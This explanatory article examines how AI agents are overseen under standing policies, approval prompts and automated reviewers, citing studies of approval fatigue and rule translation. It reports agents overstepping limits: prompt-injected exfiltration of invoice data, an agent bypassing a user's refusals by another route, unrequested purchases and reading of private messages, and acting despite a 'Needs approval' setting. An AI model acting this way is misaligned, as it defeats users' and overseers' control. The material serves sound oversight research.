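# Oversight of AI agents that act on standing instructions without approval for each action

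## What a standing policy is and how it replaces approval

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command, sending an email or placing an order, and other programs carry them out. A person can keep control of an agent through *per-action approval*, in which the agent stops before every action and proceeds only if someone says yes. The alternative is a *standing policy*, a set of instructions given in advance that lets the agent take a whole class of actions without asking again. A family might let an agent reorder groceries every week, and a software team might let one run its tests whenever the code changes. The *user* is the person or organisation that sets the policy and on whose behalf the agent acts. The *provider* is the company that makes or runs the agent.

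### Agents and tool calls

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains standards for online login, defines agents as identified and authorised software that uses language models to interact with outside resources. Unlike conventional software, which follows rules a programmer wrote beforehand, an agent makes its choices while it runs, using whatever material it has. Its instructions are also less explicit than a click on a "Buy" button, which clearly records what someone wanted. An agent may receive a photograph of an invoice with a spoken comment, or a long email thread forwarded with one line on top, and must work out what the person has authorised.

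A language model by itself only produces output such as text. To act, it needs *tools*, which are functions that a developer makes available to it. One tool might run a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), and another might submit an order. A *tool call* is a single use of a tool. The model writes the name of the tool and its inputs, the software around the model runs the tool and returns the result, and the model then chooses its next call. A short instruction can lead to dozens of tool calls.

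Most controls on agents apply after the agent requests a tool and before the software runs it. At that point, the software can ask a person to approve the request, check it against a list of rules, pass it to a second model for review, or run the tool without any of these checks.

### How an approval becomes a rule

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programming, offers several of these controls in one product. In its Manual mode, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the agent stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. A typical prompt, which Anthropic reproduces in its documentation, shows a command that runs a project's tests and offers four answers:

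- yes
- yes, and don't ask again for commands of this form
- yes, and switch to auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in the person's place
- no

Two of the three ways to approve an action also stop later prompts of the same kind. If the user picks "don't ask again" for a shell command, Claude Code saves a rule in a settings file, and the rule applies to later sessions anywhere in that code repository. A user who chose the option just to get past a prompt has set a standing policy, possibly without thinking of it as one. Anthropic limits the risk by offering the option only when the prompt can show everything the new rule would allow.

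The pressure to replace approvals with rules comes mostly from the number of requests. South expects users to face thousands of authorisation requests as agents spread, and warns that they will start approving by reflex. But the white paper also says that giving a flexible agent permission in advance conflicts with *least privilege*, the security principle that software should have only the access its present job requires. A rule for future purchases has to cover ones that nobody has thought of yet, so it will nearly always grant more access than any one of them needs.

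### A household agent

Suppose a household connects an agent to its grocery and bank accounts and gives it three instructions: buy the usual groceries up to $120 a week, pay utility bills under $200, and refuse everything else. The grocery and utility instructions are *allow rules*, which let actions run automatically. "Refuse everything else" is a *never rule*, which blocks actions. The household has written no *ask rule*, which would send an action to the user for a decision.

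On Monday the agent spends $64 on milk, bread and vegetables without anyone reviewing the order. On Thursday it prepares another basket for $70, which would bring the week's total to $134, so that order cannot go through as it stands. It pays a water bill of $85. After a cold month, it refuses a $212 electricity bill, although the household owes the money and would have approved the payment at once. An ask rule for bills of $200 and over would have referred this one to a person. Refusing the bill may lead to a late fee, even though refusal looks like the safe choice when one writes the policy.

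Arithmetic settles these cases. The terms "usual" and "utility bill" are harder to apply. If the shop has run out of the household's brand of coffee, does a more expensive brand count as usual? Does a birthday cake in a basket of otherwise familiar things? Is the broadband bill a utility bill? With per-action approval, the household could have answered any of these questions in a second. Under the policy, the agent answers them as they come up, and its answers may change from one week to the next. The defining feature of a standing policy for an agent is that the user describes a class of actions and the agent judges which actions fit.

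### What sets it apart from a task, a script and full access

A long task can look much like a standing policy from outside. An agent told to "book a weekend in Lisbon for under $900" might work for several hours and make a hundred tool calls without asking for approval. But the task ends, and the person who set it will see the result. The grocery rule has no end date, so it still applies when the family is away, or after a baby or a rise in prices has changed what "usual" means. Permissions in Claude Code differ in a similar way. According to Anthropic, approval to modify files lasts until the session closes, while a saved approval for a shell command carries over into future sessions.

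A bank standing order continues indefinitely, but it requires no judgment because the bank sends the same sum to the same payee on the same date. The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) describes this type of automation as following rigid rules without deviation, with an operator making any decision the rules do not cover. When a standing order goes wrong, either the customer gave the wrong instruction or the bank failed to follow it. The household agent can also fail in a third way. Even when the instruction is sensible and the software runs as its makers intended, the agent can buy the wrong thing because it interpreted "usual" in a way the household did not mean.

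Full access is different again, because it does not limit the agent to a class of permitted actions. Claude Code's bypassPermissions mode skips nearly all prompts, and Anthropic advises people to use it only in isolated environments where the agent cannot cause damage. Allow rules have no effect in this mode, but rules that forbid an action still apply. An agent in this mode with a short list of prohibitions is a borderline case, because it has a policy of sorts that permits anything the user did not forbid. The household's policy instead names what is permitted and forbids the rest. If the shop offers a delivery subscription that nobody had in mind when writing the rules, an agent with only a list of prohibitions may sign up for it, while the household's agent should turn it down.

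### The forms in use in 2026

In coding agents, a standing policy is usually a list of permission rules. One configuration in Anthropic's documentation lets Claude Code run a project's scripts and record changes without asking, but blocks commands that begin with "git push", which would send the code to a shared server. Claude Code enforces these rules whatever the model tries to do.

The standing policy for OpenClaw, a personal agent that people run on their own machines and reach through messaging apps, is closer to a job description. *Standing orders*, part of the maker's documentation, describes these orders as "permanent operating authority" for defined programs of work. They share only a name with the bank's standing orders. Each program states its scope, the triggers that start it, the approval gates where a person must sign off, and the escalation rules for when the agent should stop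 and ask. In a sample program for household or business finances, the agent sorts transactions and writes reports without approval, but its recommendations need the owner's consent. It sends an immediate alert for any single item over $500, flags in its report any category more than 20% over budget, and has to ask about any transaction it cannot recognise.

In another sample, the owner reviews every social media post for the first 30 days, and after that the agent has standing approval. Per-action approval here serves as a probation period, though a slightly odd one, since it ends after a fixed time regardless of how the first month's posts turned out. OpenClaw's more careful general advice is to begin with narrow authority, widen it as trust grows, and read the agent's logs every week.

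An OpenClaw standing order is ordinary text in a file that the software loads into the model's context at the start of each session. A scheduled job can enforce the timing, but the scope and limits are only instructions that the model is supposed to follow. OpenClaw's security documentation calls guardrails in the system prompt (the background instructions a model receives) "soft guidance only" and leaves hard enforcement to separate controls, such as its rules for shell commands, which the machine running the command checks. If the household wrote its $120 limit only into a standing order, the limit would hold only as long as the model followed it.

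Anthropic's Claude Tag, in public beta, accepts scheduled jobs such as watching a channel or posting status updates, which Anthropic's *Set up routines* calls routines. Some payment systems for agents have the user sign a set of limits on future purchases.

### Levels of automation, consent and exception

Engineers were working on this division of labour long before language models. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remotely operated underwater vehicles and mechanical arms, and proposed a ten-level scale from full human control to full automation. Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* explains that they did so because people at the time tended to think of a system as either automated or not. The levels are paraphrased below.

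| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job, up to handing it to the computer to carry out |
| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options |
| 3 | The computer works out the options and suggests one |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not take it |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and informs the person in time to stop it |
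| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and determines whether to report |
| 10 | The computer determines whether to do the job at all, and whether to report |

Per-action approval is level 5. Under the household's policy, a grocery order is at level 7 if the agent always sends a receipt and at level 8 if it only keeps a log that somebody has to open. If the agent announced each basket the evening before and left time to cancel, the order would be at level 6. Concert tickets, which the policy forbids the agent to buy, are at level 1 because a person has to buy them. One policy can therefore put an agent's tasks at several levels.

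The scale also describes only who decides about a given action, and omits any decision someone made weeks earlier about actions of that kind. A household with three careful rules and a household that wrote "do whatever you think is best" could both have an agent at level 7. Sheridan notes in his book that the levels in the original report were never intended as guidance for design, a caution that seems right for standing policies.

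A second pair of aviation terms comes closer. The NASA report *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991) distinguishes *management by consent* from *management by exception*. Under management by consent, the automation works toward its assigned goals but needs its manager's consent before each new phase or certain critical procedures. The Airbus A320, for instance, would not start a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot took an enabling action. Under management by exception, the automation does everything the mission requires unless the pilot objects. Flight management systems of the period could already fly an entire route this way.

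*Automation management strategies* surveyed 206 airline pilots, who strongly preferred to be asked first (management by consent), most often citing control as the reason. Their preference shifted toward management by exception when time was short, when workload was high, or when the task was not critical. Weekly groceries in a busy home meet at least two of those conditions. 78.2% of the pilots said that automation had surprised them at some point. The survey recorded preferences and past experience, so it doesn't show which arrangement leads to fewer mistakes.

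A standing policy combines the two. The household consents once to a class of purchases, and each purchase then goes ahead by exception, meaning unless the household objects. But the household may not get the chance to object. A pilot is in the cockpit while the aircraft flies its route, whereas the household may be asleep when the agent places the order. If no notice arrives before the delivery, nobody can object in time. The original consent can also come to mean little. Billings pointed out that, on a strict reading, pilots consent even to a background stabilising system just because they could switch it off. The report stated that consent must be informed, and called for research into how to keep it from becoming perfunctory.

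Under a standing policy, the user decides on a rule instead of approving each action, but still has to supervise the agent. A text from HFES, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, lists the parts of supervising automation as planning the operation, programming the computer, monitoring it, diagnosing problems and intervening where necessary, and learning from experience. The household does its planning and programming in one evening, before the agent has bought anything. The rest depends on somebody paying attention later without being prompted. The National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) observed that automation was creating jobs with very high levels of responsibility and very little to do. Bainbridge (1983), writing about industrial plants, found it ironic that operators had to take over in abnormal conditions after a machine had handled all the normal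 ones. The household equivalent is a person who has not looked at a grocery order for two months and now has to explain a strange charge.

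## What approving each action catches and misses

Per-action approval gives a person the chance to stop any action before it happens, and a standing policy removes most of those chances. How much the user loses depends on how often people notice a bad action in an approval prompt and refuse it. In experiments with the kinds of prompt in use in 2026, that rate ranged from about one in seven to three in five.

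### One dangerous command in a session

The low figure comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. A research vendor hired them for a coding study, which took place in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Approving the prompt did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

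Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The *automated reviewer*, the second model in Claude Code's auto mode, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. The reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed 6 that testers had refused.

By subtraction, the tester and the reviewer both blocked 137 commands and both missed 110. People caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed, about 5%. If people did equally well as a second check behind the reviewer, the share of dangerous commands stopped would rise from 89% to just under 90%.

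The testers also did worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. Some of the decline may reflect which testers got that far, because those who click quickly would reach a fiftieth prompt more often than slow readers, and Anthropic does not say whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point. But even early on, testers let through about 83% of the dangerous commands, so long sessions cannot be the main reason they missed them.

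### Approval fatigue and habituation

*Approval fatigue* is the decline in attention as people face many similar approval prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from earlier in 2026, gives it as a reason for building the automated reviewer. Security researchers had already spent years studying a closely related problem, *habituation*, in which a person's response to something weakens as it repeats. The usual explanation is that people form a mental model of a warning when they first see it, then rely on that model when a similar warning appears and hardly look at the new text. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues used brain scans in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* and found that activity in visual areas fell sharply after only the second exposure to a warning.

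In an early large-scale case of user approval, Android once listed an app's requested permissions at installation and let the user cancel. Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 users online and observed 25 in a laboratory for *Android Permissions* (2012). In both groups, 17% paid attention to the list.

In *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues had people answer the same dialog box repeatedly, then changed a line of text inside it. With heavier repetition, the share of people who responded to the change fell to a third. The share did not decline for two designs, both of which forced people to interact with the changed line.

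The closest precedent for per-action approval is a three-week field experiment from 2018. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues asked 102 students to install and rate apps on their own phones, from a store that the researchers secretly ran. The students were told to refuse any app that requested one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card. They passed a quiz on the list and risked losing course credit if they rated too many forbidden apps. At the start they refused 87% of the risky apps. By the end, the rate had fallen to 55% among students whose permission warning always looked the same, and to 76% among those whose warning kept changing appearance. Attention partly recovered after a day without warnings.

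These students saw fewer than five warnings per weekday on average. Anthropic describes developers making dozens or hundreds of such decisions a day, but people evidently can become habituated with fewer. A household that approves two grocery orders a week may stay alert. If the same agent also asks about emails, bills and calendar entries, the household could easily get more than five requests a day.

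Old habits may partly explain why the students started at 87% and Anthropic's testers at 17%. *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) found that habituation to frequent, harmless notifications carries over to a security warning that appears only once, so a tester could have been inattentive from the first prompt. But the students also only had to check each warning for items on a short, plain-English list of forbidden things, while the testers had to recognise the danger in a shell command for themselves.

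### What the prompt does not show

Users often can't tell from a command what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports from users of agents that work with files, and traced 105 of them partly to failures of user review. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative. One prompt showed the command "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

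Even a fully legible approval prompt can fail to reveal a breach. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor summary totals only. Midway, planted instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The request looks acceptable because the user allowed emails to the auditor and the file name is unremarkable. The prompt doesn't show that the agent put raw invoice rows in the file several steps earlier.

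Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 12 approval decisions each, half of them on unsafe requests. People who saw a short description of the action approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Showing the exact details of the action reduced this to 43%, and adding the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps reduced it to 32.5%. When the same facts as in the log were organised around the consequence of approving, people approved 24%. Supplying the facts reduced unsafe approvals much more than reorganising them did, and the effect of reorganising is uncertain because its statistical interval includes zero.

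Better prompts take longer to read. The median decision took 33 seconds with the version organised around consequences, compared with 16 seconds with the short description. For someone who sees a hundred prompts a day, that is roughly 55 minutes instead of 27. People using the fuller version also approved fewer of the legitimate requests, 86% compared with 92%. A developer who already finds the prompts tiresome might well switch them off if they got longer.

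Refusing an action can also fail to stop what the user objects to. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners, one of whom had refused several requests from a coding agent. The agent stopped asking and carried on by another route, and the practitioner could not tell whether that route respected the refusals. Users often want the agent to find an alternative, but it cannot tell from a refusal alone whether the user objects to that one command or to the whole approach.

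### How far the 13.6% figure travels

People were more alert in other experiments than in Anthropic's. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people who approved every action blocked 59.6% of *overreach* (actions beyond what the user asked for or authorised).

| Study | Reviewers | Unsafe or unrequested actions among the prompts | Share blocked |
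|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Yan, plain-language prompts | 34 people outside the software industry | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Vance and colleagues, unchanging phone warning | 55 students | More than a third | 87% at first, 55% after three weeks |

People blocked the smallest share of bad requests in Anthropic's experiment, where such requests were rarest. Someone who sees a bad request every two or three prompts has a reason to keep reading. Bad requests are probably about as rare in real coding sessions as in Anthropic's experiment, so the higher figures may overstate how well per-action approval works. The comparison is loose, however, because the tasks, prompts and people also differed.

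Anthropic's test set-up may also have lowered its figure. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose. *Improving Computer Security Dialogs*, a thesis on attention to warnings, notes that people take more risks in a laboratory than in daily life. A developer reviewing a command in a familiar project would also know which folders hold the only copy of something. Both differences should make real users better reviewers than the testers, though nobody has measured by how much.

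Any particular reviewer may also do much better or worse than the average. In its earlier engineering post, Anthropic conceded that for someone who carefully approves every action, switching to the automated reviewer is "arguably a regression". The experiment gives good reason to doubt that many people review this carefully for a whole session, but it does not show that a careful person who knows the project would miss six out of seven dangerous commands.

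### What approval rates and flagged sessions can show

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in its earlier post. It takes the higher figure as a sign that many people approve by reflex, though it says most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

Users can have similar approval rates even if some catch far more dangerous commands than others. Suppose that one approval prompt in a hundred is for a dangerous command, and that users reject 2% of the harmless ones for unrelated reasons. A user who catches every dangerous command will approve 97.0% of all prompts, and a user who catches only 13.6% of them will approve 97.9%.

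OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs most actions inside a *sandbox*, a restricted environment that limits what a program can reach. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a snapshot of internal use in which 720 of 10,000 actions needed to leave the sandbox. An automated reviewer approved 713 of them and denied 7. Its approval rate of about 99% is higher than that of Claude Code's users, even though an automated reviewer does not tire. In a separate test on synthetic cases of overreach, the same reviewer denied about 90%.

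After their interviews, Salerno and colleagues surveyed 107 practitioners about permissions. 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. People probably overstate their own care, so actual reviews may be less careful than these figures suggest. By their own account, practitioners pay more attention when a request looks risky and less when it looks familiar, which helps little when a dangerous command resembles the routine ones before it.

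Anthropic's evidence on actual harm comes from sessions its safety systems flagged for review in May and June 2026, among accounts that had opted in to data use. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm as severe as deleting rows from a production database (the live data a business runs on), without an explicit request, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% under automated review. The rate was higher under manual approval at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

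Sessions were not assigned to a mode at random, because automated review was optional at the time. Anthropic advised users to keep careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure. If users followed that advice, the agent would have had access to more production systems in the manual sessions, creating more opportunity for severe harm whoever was reviewing. The flagging could also distort the comparison. If an attempted action is enough to flag a session, every attempt that the automated reviewer blocked would add a harmless session to the automated group and lower that group's percentage. Manual sessions also included some automatic approval, since about half of command-line users had saved at least one rule that lets shell commands run without a prompt.

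The 6.3% and 2.4% figures therefore differ in the same direction as the experiment's results, but they are weak evidence of what would happen if a given user changed modes. They also aren't rates for ordinary use, because they count only sessions that had already triggered an alarm.

Anthropic also gains from fewer interruptions. It reports that team and enterprise customers who use automated review ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase), and it advertises in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions. It published the tester study to support making automated review the default. This interest is a reason for someone else to repeat the experiment with developers working on their own projects, though it doesn't make the counts wrong.

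The software developer Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a commentary with the same title as Anthropic's announcement, agreed that the automated reviewer is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He also noted that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resisting planted instructions. Independent studies by Hossain and colleagues and by Yan also found that people approved a large share of the requests they should have refused, though neither found a failure rate close to 86%.

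### Why people reject plans

Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so people who click through commands are apparently willing to read a plan and push back. A plan usually arrives before the work begins, while the user still has the goal in mind, and it explains the proposed work in ordinary language. The review *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that plans and *diffs* (displays of exactly what would change in a file) give the reviewer the most information, while single-line commands, which account for most approval prompts, give the least.

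The 39% does not show how often users notice dangerous steps, because Anthropic did not hide such steps in plans and count how many people noticed. Users may reject a plan because they prefer a different design or forgot to mention something. A plan also cannot cover what happens after approval. In the invoice example, a plan to reconcile the accounts and email the totals would have been sound until the agent read the vendor's note.

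The figure suggests that people are more useful as reviewers when the question is what they want. The household with the grocery agent knows better than any reviewer whether a more expensive coffee is acceptable, and needs no technical knowledge to decide. Judging whether a long shell command will delete something important takes expertise and steady attention, and in Anthropic's experiment the automated reviewer was far better at it than people were.

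Some evidence also favours asking for approval less often. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that people did not want to check every step of a long task, though they wanted some checkpoints before the end, when many agents first ask for confirmation. One participant would rather have done the job alone than check every step. People were content with fewer checks when the agent was accurate. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) modelled a reviewer who tires a little with each request, and found that beyond a certain point, sending the reviewer more actions makes the outcome less safe. The paper calculated this from scored actions, without human participants, so that point depends on how fast reviewers are assumed to tire.

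For high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should show whether an action can be undone, and that irreversible actions should carry a stronger warning or require a second confirmation. A developer might then see three prompts a day, each about something important, and have time to find out what each command does.

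## How people's wishes become rules for the agent

Deciding routine cases in advance spares a user many prompts, but software can apply a decision only if someone has put it in a form the software can check. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) divides this process into three steps. First, the user specifies a policy, for instance by typing a sentence or picking from a menu. The system then derives an internal rule from that policy. Finally, something has to enforce the rule while the agent works.

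A household that wants "the usual groceries up to $120 a week" can end up with something else in three ways. It may forget to mention something it cares about. The system may turn "usual" into the wrong list of products. Or the rule may be right, but the agent may have a second way to place orders that the check enforcing the rule does not cover.

### What people want to hand over

People usually want an AI system to do part of a task rather than all or none of it. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults about 45 everyday and work tasks, with each person rating nine. The main question was how much of a task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. "The entire amount" made up 15.0% of answers and "none" 16.0%, so more than two thirds fell in between. The share answering "the entire amount" was 25.3% for communication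 tasks, and the share answering "none" was 31.8% for mental health and emotional support. Personal finance had above-average shares of both answers.

People who wanted at least some automation also described how the system should work. One wanted help with scheduling, but wrote that the AI should "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Wheeler and colleagues emphasise this pattern, which they call bounded autonomy, but only 8.8% of the usable answers explicitly asked for review, approval or the final say. By comparison, 48.0% asked the AI to carry out the task or produce the result. The question did not mention approval, so 8.8% probably underestimates the share of people who wanted this control. The scenarios were hypothetical, and the respondents knew AI well. No task involved buying groceries or paying bills, and the closest was managing subscriptions.

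Students who used a real agent also wanted to keep the last step for themselves. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), participants generally rated the agent's results as successful, yet some regretted that it had acted without authorisation, especially when it handled email. Even when they had requested an action, they expected to approve its final step separately. A rule that simply allows email would let the agent send a message that the person wanted it to write but meant to send themselves.

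Users also leave a lot unsaid. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts and found 4,367 that described an agent mishandling delegated work. They point out that an instruction such as "fix a piece of code" gives the agent both the authority to do the task and discretion over how to do it. In a follow-up study with 73 experienced users, the failures that participants rated as most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. People who write rules from experience may therefore miss the most serious failures, because they can only guard against problems they have noticed.

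### Menus, sentences and standing answers

Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed systems, most from academic papers, that differ widely in what users can specify. Six accept rules in ordinary language, and five offer fixed choices such as "always", "once" and "never". Another five require no rules from the user and predict a policy from the request or its context. The rest use security labels, structured rules or, in one case, any code the user writes. Of the five commercial agents in the survey, four offered menus and one had no permission settings.

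Menus are quick to use, but they leave out most of what the household wants. An "Always allow" setting on a payment tool can't include a weekly limit or a list of payees. In *PAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues describe the same problem with existing online authorisation, which grants access to a transfer tool when the user only wanted to send $100 to Bob. They propose that the request itself determine what the agent may do. That suits a single task, but the limits of a standing policy have to come from another source.

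A menu can also offer narrower choices. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants reported that they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts. The researchers built a system in which every "Always Allow" has a limit, such as a particular folder. Participants granted these limited permissions 3.5 times as often as they chose "Always Allow" in a comparison system, where it covered the whole tool. Some also wrote their own limits, confining the agent to one folder or to email addresses at one company. The sample is small, but the result makes sense, because people may be more willing to give permission in advance when it covers less.

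The largest body of data on standing answers concerns personal information. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 205 people trained an imaginary assistant by deciding which data it could pass to various tools. For each item, they could choose to always share it, never share it, or share or withhold it this time and be asked again. At least once, 95.1% chose a standing answer, probably meaning either "always share" or "never share". Wu and colleagues describe them all as having chosen "always share", but their breakdown gives 82.8% for that option and 68.0% for "never share".

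Participants look more cautious when answers are counted instead of people. On average, 33.8% of answers were "always share" and 10.7% were "never share". The rest, more than half, left the next case open. "Always share" made up 55.6% of answers about entertainment, 32.2% about shopping and 22.2% about finance. Participants often shared too much. Only 3.0% never shared data that the task did not need, and when participants mistook unneeded data for necessary data, they shared it about 78% of the time.

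Wu and colleagues then tried to spare people the work by training a model to predict their standing answers. It was right 85.1% of the time, but it would have shared data in 15.2% of the cases where the person had refused. Accuracy rose to 94.4% when the model answered only the requests where it was confident, about a quarter of the total. A household that relied on such predictions would have no written rules to consult when the agent did something odd. Extending a single answer into a broader rule is also risky. Yan cites tests with simulated users in which a rule that suited one case did not fit a later one.

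### Turning a sentence into a rule

The table below shows how the household's policy might look when written for software. It includes the ask rule for large bills that the household left out the first time.

| What the household wants | Rule | What someone has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| The usual groceries, up to $120 a week | **Allow** orders from one named shop if every item appears in the last three months of orders and the total since Monday stays at or below $120 | Whether three months defines "usual", when the week starts, and whether delivery fees count |
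| Utility bills under $200 | **Allow** payments under $200 to the electricity, gas, water and broadband companies | Whether broadband is a utility, and whether $200 applies to each bill or to each company per month |
| A say over large bills | **Ask** about payments of $200 or more to those companies | Who gets the question, and what happens if nobody answers |
| Nothing else | **Never** make any other order or payment | Whether a charge inside a permitted bill counts as another purchase |

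If the household types only the sentences in the first column, a model will make the decisions in the last. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) places the main difficulty in interpreting and checking the plain-language request, not in writing the code. In *ActPlane* (2026), a model took 34 minutes to translate 607 written policies for coding agents into rules that compiled, meaning that the software accepted them as valid. Only two needed a second attempt. But a grocery rule with a limit of $1,200 would compile even if the household meant $120. To check meaning, the researchers had two model-based agents cross-check all the policies and had people review 100 of them.

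Obvious mistranslations are fairly easy to catch. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) tests a step in which a model compares each rule with the original sentence. This step caught all 120 cases in which the researchers had swapped permissions and prohibitions. Five other errors escaped the method's checks. All five were well-formed rules that stayed close to the sentence's wording, and three had lost a condition. For the household, a similar error would be a rule that allows the usual groceries but omits the $120 limit, which would look right to anyone reading quickly.

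A translated rule can also fail when someone uses words that its author did not expect. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested ten automatic translations of an airline's customer service policy on new tasks, and three reached the full score. Two versions contained a rule for recognising why a customer wanted to cancel, but neither rule recognised one customer's phrasing.

One safeguard is to show users the formal rule produced from their request. In *AC4A* (2026), a person can ask the system to grant calendar access for July, then check and edit the formal permission before it takes effect. This helps if the person can understand the permission and remembers what else is in force. Permissions in this system can overlap, so removing one may leave the access in place under another. For example, if a household deleted a rule to pay the gas company, the agent could still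 pay the company under a broader rule for utilities.

### Sorting tools by what they do

A user could avoid much of this by writing rules about consequences, such as "never delete anything", and leaving the system to work out which tools delete things. In a version Yan built, a model reads each tool's name, description and list of inputs, and sorts the tool into categories such as spending, sending and deleting. The user's rule for a category then applies to every tool in it.

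To test the sorting, Yan had three people label 120 tools, then simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The system failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged in the forbidden category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. When Yan had the system send doubtful cases to the user, the share of forbidden tools that could run without review fell to 11%, but the share of other tools that were unnecessarily blocked or sent to the user rose to 7%. The improvement was small because the model was often confident when it was wrong. Only 3 of the 120 tools fell below the confidence level that triggered a question.

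The model also sorted difficult tools inconsistently. Yan ran ten of them through the model ten times each, and five received different action labels on different runs. Ten clear-cut tools got the same labels every time. The system stores a label after the first sorting, so a user would not see it change, but two households with the same tools and the same "never" rule could have different protection.

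Yan chose many ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so errors may be rarer among ordinary ones, but nobody in this test tried to disguise a tool with a misleading description. The model also judges a tool without seeing the individual call. If a shop provides one tool for both checking prices and placing orders, a rule about spending applies to both or to neither. Yan concludes that the sorter is not reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself.

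### What enforces the rule in practice

Twelve of the 21 proposals in Michael and Roesner's review enforce rules deterministically. Program code or the user's decision determines whether an action may run, and no model judges compliance. This makes the result more predictable, but mistaken rules are enforced too. None of the 21 combined deterministic enforcement with formally defined rules and little effort for the user. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

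The commercial agents did better on later changes, but they tended toward one of two extremes. Michael and Roesner tried Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, ChatGPT's chat mode and ChatGPT's agent mode in May and June 2026. Some asked for approval constantly. ChatGPT's chat mode required it for every action that had a permission attached, and Michael and Roesner found no way to grant it in advance. When a product did not ask, it usually relied on an automated reviewer that users could hardly see or adjust. ChatGPT's agent mode, which works in a remote browser, had no permissions to set and opened Gmail freely.

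Claude had a setting called "Needs approval", which sounds like a rule to ask first. With it selected, Claude still created an email draft without asking, and a browser log recorded that no approval was required. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. They concluded that a model was sometimes deciding for the user, and that users could avoid this only by disabling the tool. An unsent draft does little harm, but users who chose this setting could not know which actions it covered.

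Codex was more open about its automated reviewer. The reviewer was off unless the user turned it on, but then it applied to every tool in the session. Users could not withdraw Claude Cowork's access to a folder once they had granted it. A new session started without the permission, but an old one still had it when reopened. Michael and Roesner could not inspect any of the products' code, and the products all change quickly, so the findings describe how the products behaved in mid-2026.

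### An experiment with user-written rules

In August 2026, Yan tested whether people's own rules protect them when the translation and enforcement both work. The 113 participants were in the United States and did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of 18 actions, including sorting email, getting to the airport and tidying up travel plans. Eleven actions were part of the assigned tasks, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the person's private messages.

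One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model had decided beforehand which actions could run and which needed a person's approval. The third group set a rule of allow, ask or never for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Yan assigned the actions to categories by hand, so the sorting errors described above could not affect the result.

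| | Approval of every action | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time per person, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
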